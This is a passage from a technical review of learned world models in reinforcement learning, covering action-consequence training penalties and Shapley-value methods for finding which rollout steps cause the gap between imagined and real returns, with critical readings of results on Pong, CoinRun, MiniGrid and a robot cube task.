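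Resani and Shi also used the pairs to find which object an action affects first and how the effect spreads. This worked in a simulated chain of objects as long as the observations were frequent enough. When two stages of the spread fell between observations, accuracy for the direct links dropped from 0.999 to 0.549. A chain in which A affects B and B affects C then looks the same as a fork in which A affects both. The error of the model's ordinary predictions hardly changed, so it did not reveal the problem.

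Better effect prediction did not improve planning. After full fine-tuning with the penalty, LeWM's success rate on Push-T fell from 94 to 54 per cent. The control fell to 58 per cent, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning on the pairs. Adding a small component to the frozen model avoided the drop but did not improve on the original, with success rates of 87.7 and 87.8 per cent respectively over 600 episodes.

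Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, use a penalty that targets the planner's choice more directly. For a recorded step, they look for a slightly different action that, according to the model, fits the same outcome better. When they tried such actions in the simulator, the results were further from the recorded outcome. A planner with that outcome as its goal would therefore have ranked the wrong action higher. Their method penalises the model during training when these alternatives fit better, on average, than the recorded actions, and it needs no paired runs.

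With this penalty, LeWM's planning success rose from 67 to 72 per cent on Reacher, from 81 to 83.2 per cent on Push-T and from 59 to 65 per cent on a cube-moving task. These gains are modest. Wang and colleagues repeated the planning with five random seeds but used only one trained network for each result. Retraining the same model with another seed can change its imagined effects considerably, as it did for the Finger Spin networks.

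## Finding which steps of a rollout cause an outcome

The worst-case recursion allows the same mismatch at every step, and bounds on predicted return often do too. Suppose each step adds 0.01 to the error in the state, and each predicted reward is off by as much as its state. Over a 15-step rollout, the total reward error is 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 0.15 = 1.2. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound of this kind, which can grow with the square of the horizon. Such a bound helps a tester decide how far to trust rollouts in general, but it can't identify which step went wrong in a particular rollout, where a single step may have caused all the error.

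In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) start with a run in which an agent did worse in the real environment than in its world model, and use experiments to look for the transitions that account for the lost return.

### Swapping transitions

The experimenter picks a set of steps and replays the recorded run, using the world model to generate the reward and next state at those steps. At every other step, the replay repeats the recorded transition if its current state matches the recorded one, and uses the world model otherwise. The method therefore needs only one real run.

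Take a run of two steps that earned 4 in the real environment and would earn 10 in the world model. Suppose that replacing only the second transition raises the return to 7. Replacing only the first raises it to 10, because the replay then leaves the recorded path and the second step comes from the world model anyway. How much each step contributes depends on which one the experimenter replaces first:

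| | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace step 1, then step 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Replace step 2, then step 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The averages are the steps' Shapley values, a way of dividing a total among contributors that comes from game theory. They always add up to the whole gap, here 6. If $f(Z)$ is the rise in return when the world model supplies the steps in the set $Z$, the Shapley value of step $t$ in a run of $T$ steps is

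$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

The replacement rule biases credit toward early steps. Replacing step 2 alone gains 3 points, but its Shapley value is only 1.5 because correcting step 1 also removes the later error. A step's Shapley value is its share of the gap under this rule, which may differ from the gain from repairing that step alone.

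Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, had used the same values to divide credit among an agent's actions. Dividing credit among the transitions instead turns the method into a test of world-model error.

### Halving the trajectory

A run of $T$ steps has $2^T$ possible subsets of steps, far too many to try, so Li and colleagues treat blocks of neighbouring steps as single contributors. They split the run in half, compute a Shapley value for each block, discard any block whose value per step is below a small threshold, halve the remaining blocks, and repeat until each block is a single step.

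The main example is the Atari game Pong. The agent scores 21 in the ordinary game. In an altered version, its view of the screen blacks out at 15 randomly chosen steps of a game lasting about 1,860, and the score falls to 15. (An appendix lists a loss of 3 points, not 6, for what appears to be the same game.) Only the blackouts at steps 536 and 1311 matter. The first doesn't lead to a lost point until about step 600, so a method that attributed the loss to the steps just before it would miss this blackout.

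Steps 536 and 1311 lie in different halves of the game, so the search keeps both halves after the first round. In nearly every later round, it splits the two remaining blocks into four and tries all 16 combinations. It reaches single steps after 11 rounds and 156 rollouts.

*TimeSHAP* (2020), an older method for recurrent networks, also saves computation by grouping steps, but it treats events in the distant past as a single group, assuming that recurrent networks seldom retain them. Halving does not require an assumption about when the important steps occur.

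The compute needed rises slowly with the length of the run and quickly with the number of causal steps, $K$. Each surviving block splits in two, so $K$ causal steps in separate blocks give $2K$ blocks and $4^K$ combinations per round, whereas Li and colleagues describe the compute as proportional to $2^K$. Five causal steps need 1,024 rollouts per round, and ten need about a million. When the number exceeds the budget, the search samples combinations and its values become approximate.

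### How the search can miss a cause

Li and colleagues prove that the search finds every causal step under three assumptions. The first is that at most $K$ steps have a Shapley value of size $\delta$ or more, and all others have a value of exactly zero. The second is that a block's value differs from the sum of its steps' values by at most $\eta$, a measure of how much the steps interact. The third is that all the causal steps change the return in the same direction.

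With halving and no sampling error, the threshold must lie between $\eta$ and $2(\delta - \eta)/T$. For a game of 1,860 steps, such a threshold exists only if $\eta$ is below about a thousandth of $\delta$. The search may still succeed when $\eta$ is larger, but the guarantee requires almost no interaction within blocks.

The search can miss errors that cancel each other. Suppose the real environment and the world model pass through the same eight states but give different rewards. The real environment's reward is 3 lower at step 2, 3 higher at step 3, and 1 lower at step 7, so the gap is 1. The errors in the first half of the run sum to $3 - 3 = 0$, so the search discards that half. It ends with step 7, which accounts for the entire gap, so the result gives no sign that the search missed two errors three times as large. If the two large errors had been at steps 4 and 5, they would have fallen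 in different halves and the search would have found all three.

To fix this, Li and colleagues suggest a second search that uses the absolute change in return. It fails here too, because replacing the whole first half still leaves the return unchanged. Starting with smaller blocks would work but require more computation.

### Results with altered simulators

In the controlled tests, an ordinary simulator serves as the world model and an altered copy serves as the real environment. Li and colleagues compare their halving search with a flat method, SHAP and LIME. The flat method uses the same swaps but treats every step as a separate contributor from the start. SHAP and LIME are general methods for attributing a model's output to its inputs. Li and colleagues score each method by removing the blackouts it ranks highest and measuring how much of the lost return comes back. The table gives the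 results for Pong, with up to 5,000 rollouts for each alternative. The halving search recovered 100 per cent of the lost return at every length.

| Maximum steps | Rollouts used by halving | Flat (%) | SHAP (%) | LIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 300 | 34 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 500 | 132 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 148 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 3,000 | 156 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Li and colleagues set the number of blackouts to remove by going down the halving search's own ranking until the return recovered, then gave the other methods the same number. They also used only one recorded game per length, and the ten repetitions varied only the sampling. The more informative result is that removing just one blackout was enough in each of the four shorter runs, and removing two was enough in the full game.

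The flat method is the fairest comparison. It succeeded at 100 and 300 steps, but needed about 750 and 4,200 rollouts, respectively. SHAP and LIME replayed the game from random starting states, so they estimated which blackouts hurt on average rather than in the recorded game. Their results also depend heavily on the implementation. In the May 2026 version of Li and colleagues' paper, SHAP recovered everything at 100 steps and LIME recovered nothing at any length.

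Two variants of CoinRun, a Procgen game, tested errors in rewards and physics. In one, coins subtracted 10 points instead of adding 10, and in the other, gusts of wind cut jumps short. Halving recovered the full return in both variants at all four run lengths, from 100 to 1,000 steps, using 28 to 276 rollouts. At 1,000 steps, the flat method never succeeded with the coins and succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts with the wind. SHAP did equally badly, and LIME failed every time. Two of the ten gusts in the longest wind run accounted for the whole loss.

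The longest runs came from MiniGrid, a simple grid world in which a scripted agent circled a room and lost 0.1 points at one, two or five chosen steps. Halving found exactly those steps in runs of up to a million steps. With five penalties, it used 3,860 rollouts for 100 steps and 16,916 for a million. The flat method needed more than 100,000 rollouts for only 500 steps. SHAP recovered at most 40 per cent of the loss, and LIME at most 20 per cent. The correct steps were known independently of the search. But the penalties didn't change the agent's path, so their effects added up, and the test doesn't cover errors that spread through later states.

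### Learned world models

The main limitation of these results is that the "world models" were simulators designed to differ from the "real" environment in only a few ways, whereas a learned network is slightly wrong at almost every step. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Li and colleagues therefore added tests on learned models, including DIAMOND on Pong and LeWM on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a block.

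These tests have no known correct answer, so Li and colleagues scored the rankings by starting from the model's own rollout and inserting real transitions at the highest-ranked steps until the model predicted the real outcome. The table gives the average number of insertions needed. On Cube, each insertion covers five actions, and there are only ten possible insertions.

| Ranking | DIAMOND, Pong | LeWM, Cube |
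|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, in the direction of the gap | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| Shapley value, by size | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Error in the next frame | 6.0 | – |
| Error in the next latent state | 7.3 | 6.4 |

The Pong rollouts support the idea that a few steps produce the effect, since fewer than 3 insertions out of a possible 100 were enough on average. The Cube rollouts needed about half of all the blocks, so they don't support this idea. The search also discarded no blocks in Cube and used 1,300 rollouts, more than the 1,024 needed to try every combination of ten blocks.

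The advantage of Shapley ranking over prediction error is also uncertain, and the better Shapley ranking differed between models. On Pong, ranking by the direction of the gap needed fewer insertions than ranking by frame error in 9 rollouts and more in 3, which could easily be chance. It had a clear advantage over ranking by latent error, needing fewer insertions in 12 rollouts and more in 1. On Cube, ranking by size did better than ranking by latent error in 24 episodes and worse in 12.

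Two of the proof's assumptions fail on Cube. The two Shapley rankings differ there, and sampling error can't be the reason because the values are exact, so some blocks must have pushed the prediction in the opposite direction from the gap. Li and colleagues also report that interactions between blocks were about as large as the attributions.

In one Pong rollout, DIAMOND imagined that the ball passed the opponent at step 66, although the opponent returned it in the real game. Inserting a single real transition at a step restored the correct score for 12 of the 22 steps with non-zero values, but for only 1 of the other 78. Frame error was largest at step 70, after the imagined point. One-step tests start from real frames, so they can't detect a mistake that arises only once the imagined game has drifted.

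But a real frame also corrects drift from earlier steps. Inserting one at any step from 61 to 66 repaired the score, so the experiment shows when a correction would have been in time but doesn't identify which transition first went wrong. This problem didn't arise in the altered simulators because the recorded errors were separate events.

In a driving example with the same structure, a car waiting at a red light moved 0.10 metres with one set of generated camera images and 5.85 metres with another, in which the light turned green. Replacing 0.8 seconds of those images, starting just after the first second, kept the car still. That segment had the third-smallest prediction error of the nine segments. Li and colleagues picked this drive because its gap was the largest, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

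Average one-step error can also be misleading when comparing whole models. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three LeWM checkpoints on a navigation task, with one-step error measured relative to assuming that nothing moves. The checkpoint with the largest error, 0.83, reached 80 per cent of goals under the longer time limit, while those with errors of 0.41 and 0.12 reached 14 and 26 per cent.

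### Sparse causes and smooth averages

Averages over many rollouts can hide the few steps that cause an outcome. Over 48 games of Pong, DIAMOND overestimated the return by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps, 11.9 after 1,000 and 23.9 after 2,000. Each false point is a sudden jump in one rollout, and most steps in any one game add nothing to the error. The average still grows smoothly if jumps are equally likely at any time.

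The average error curve also varies in shape. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a comparison of world models in isolated environments, one model's error grew exponentially with the horizon, while the errors of three others grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell, probably because the object came to rest. None of these curves shows how many steps caused the error in a single rollout. Li and colleagues attributed only the first 100 steps of DIAMOND's games, where the gaps were 1 to 3 points. It is still unclear whether a few steps also explain the much larger gaps at 2,000 steps.

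### Attributing an agent's own prediction

The Cube experiment comes closest to explaining an agent's expectations, because its outcome is the planner's predicted distance from the goal. In one episode, LeWM predicted a distance of 42 when the real distance was 424, because in its imagined rollout the gripper picked the cube up again. Inserting one block of real transitions raised the prediction to 418. This explains why the prediction was wrong, but when an agent correctly expects a crash, inserting real transitions would change little.

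Li and colleagues did not test that case, so extending the method to it is an inference from these experiments. The experimenter would need a second rollout for comparison, such as one from the same state in which the agent brakes and no crash follows. Copying whole hidden states from it would bring in the effects of all its earlier steps, as the real frames did in Pong. Swapping the actions avoids this. At each step the experimenter takes the action from one sequence or the other, and the world model computes the next state from the rollout's current state. Both rollouts would need the same random draws. DreamerV3's 15-step horizon gives 32,768 combinations, few enough to run them all, so the experimenter would not need halving or the assumption that causes are sparse.

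The Shapley values would divide the predicted return among the imagined actions. Finding which hidden-state variable carried the effect would still require an alignment map and interchange interventions. But the values would provide a new test for a high-level account of the rollout, which should produce the same values when run on the same combinations of actions.

The critic complicates the choice of outcome. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), which trains its agent as DreamerV3 does, computes the training target from imagined rewards and the critic's value estimates along the rollout. Swapping one action can therefore change the target through the value of every later state. If a crash is expected after the fifteenth step, the attribution could show only which imagined actions lowered those values.
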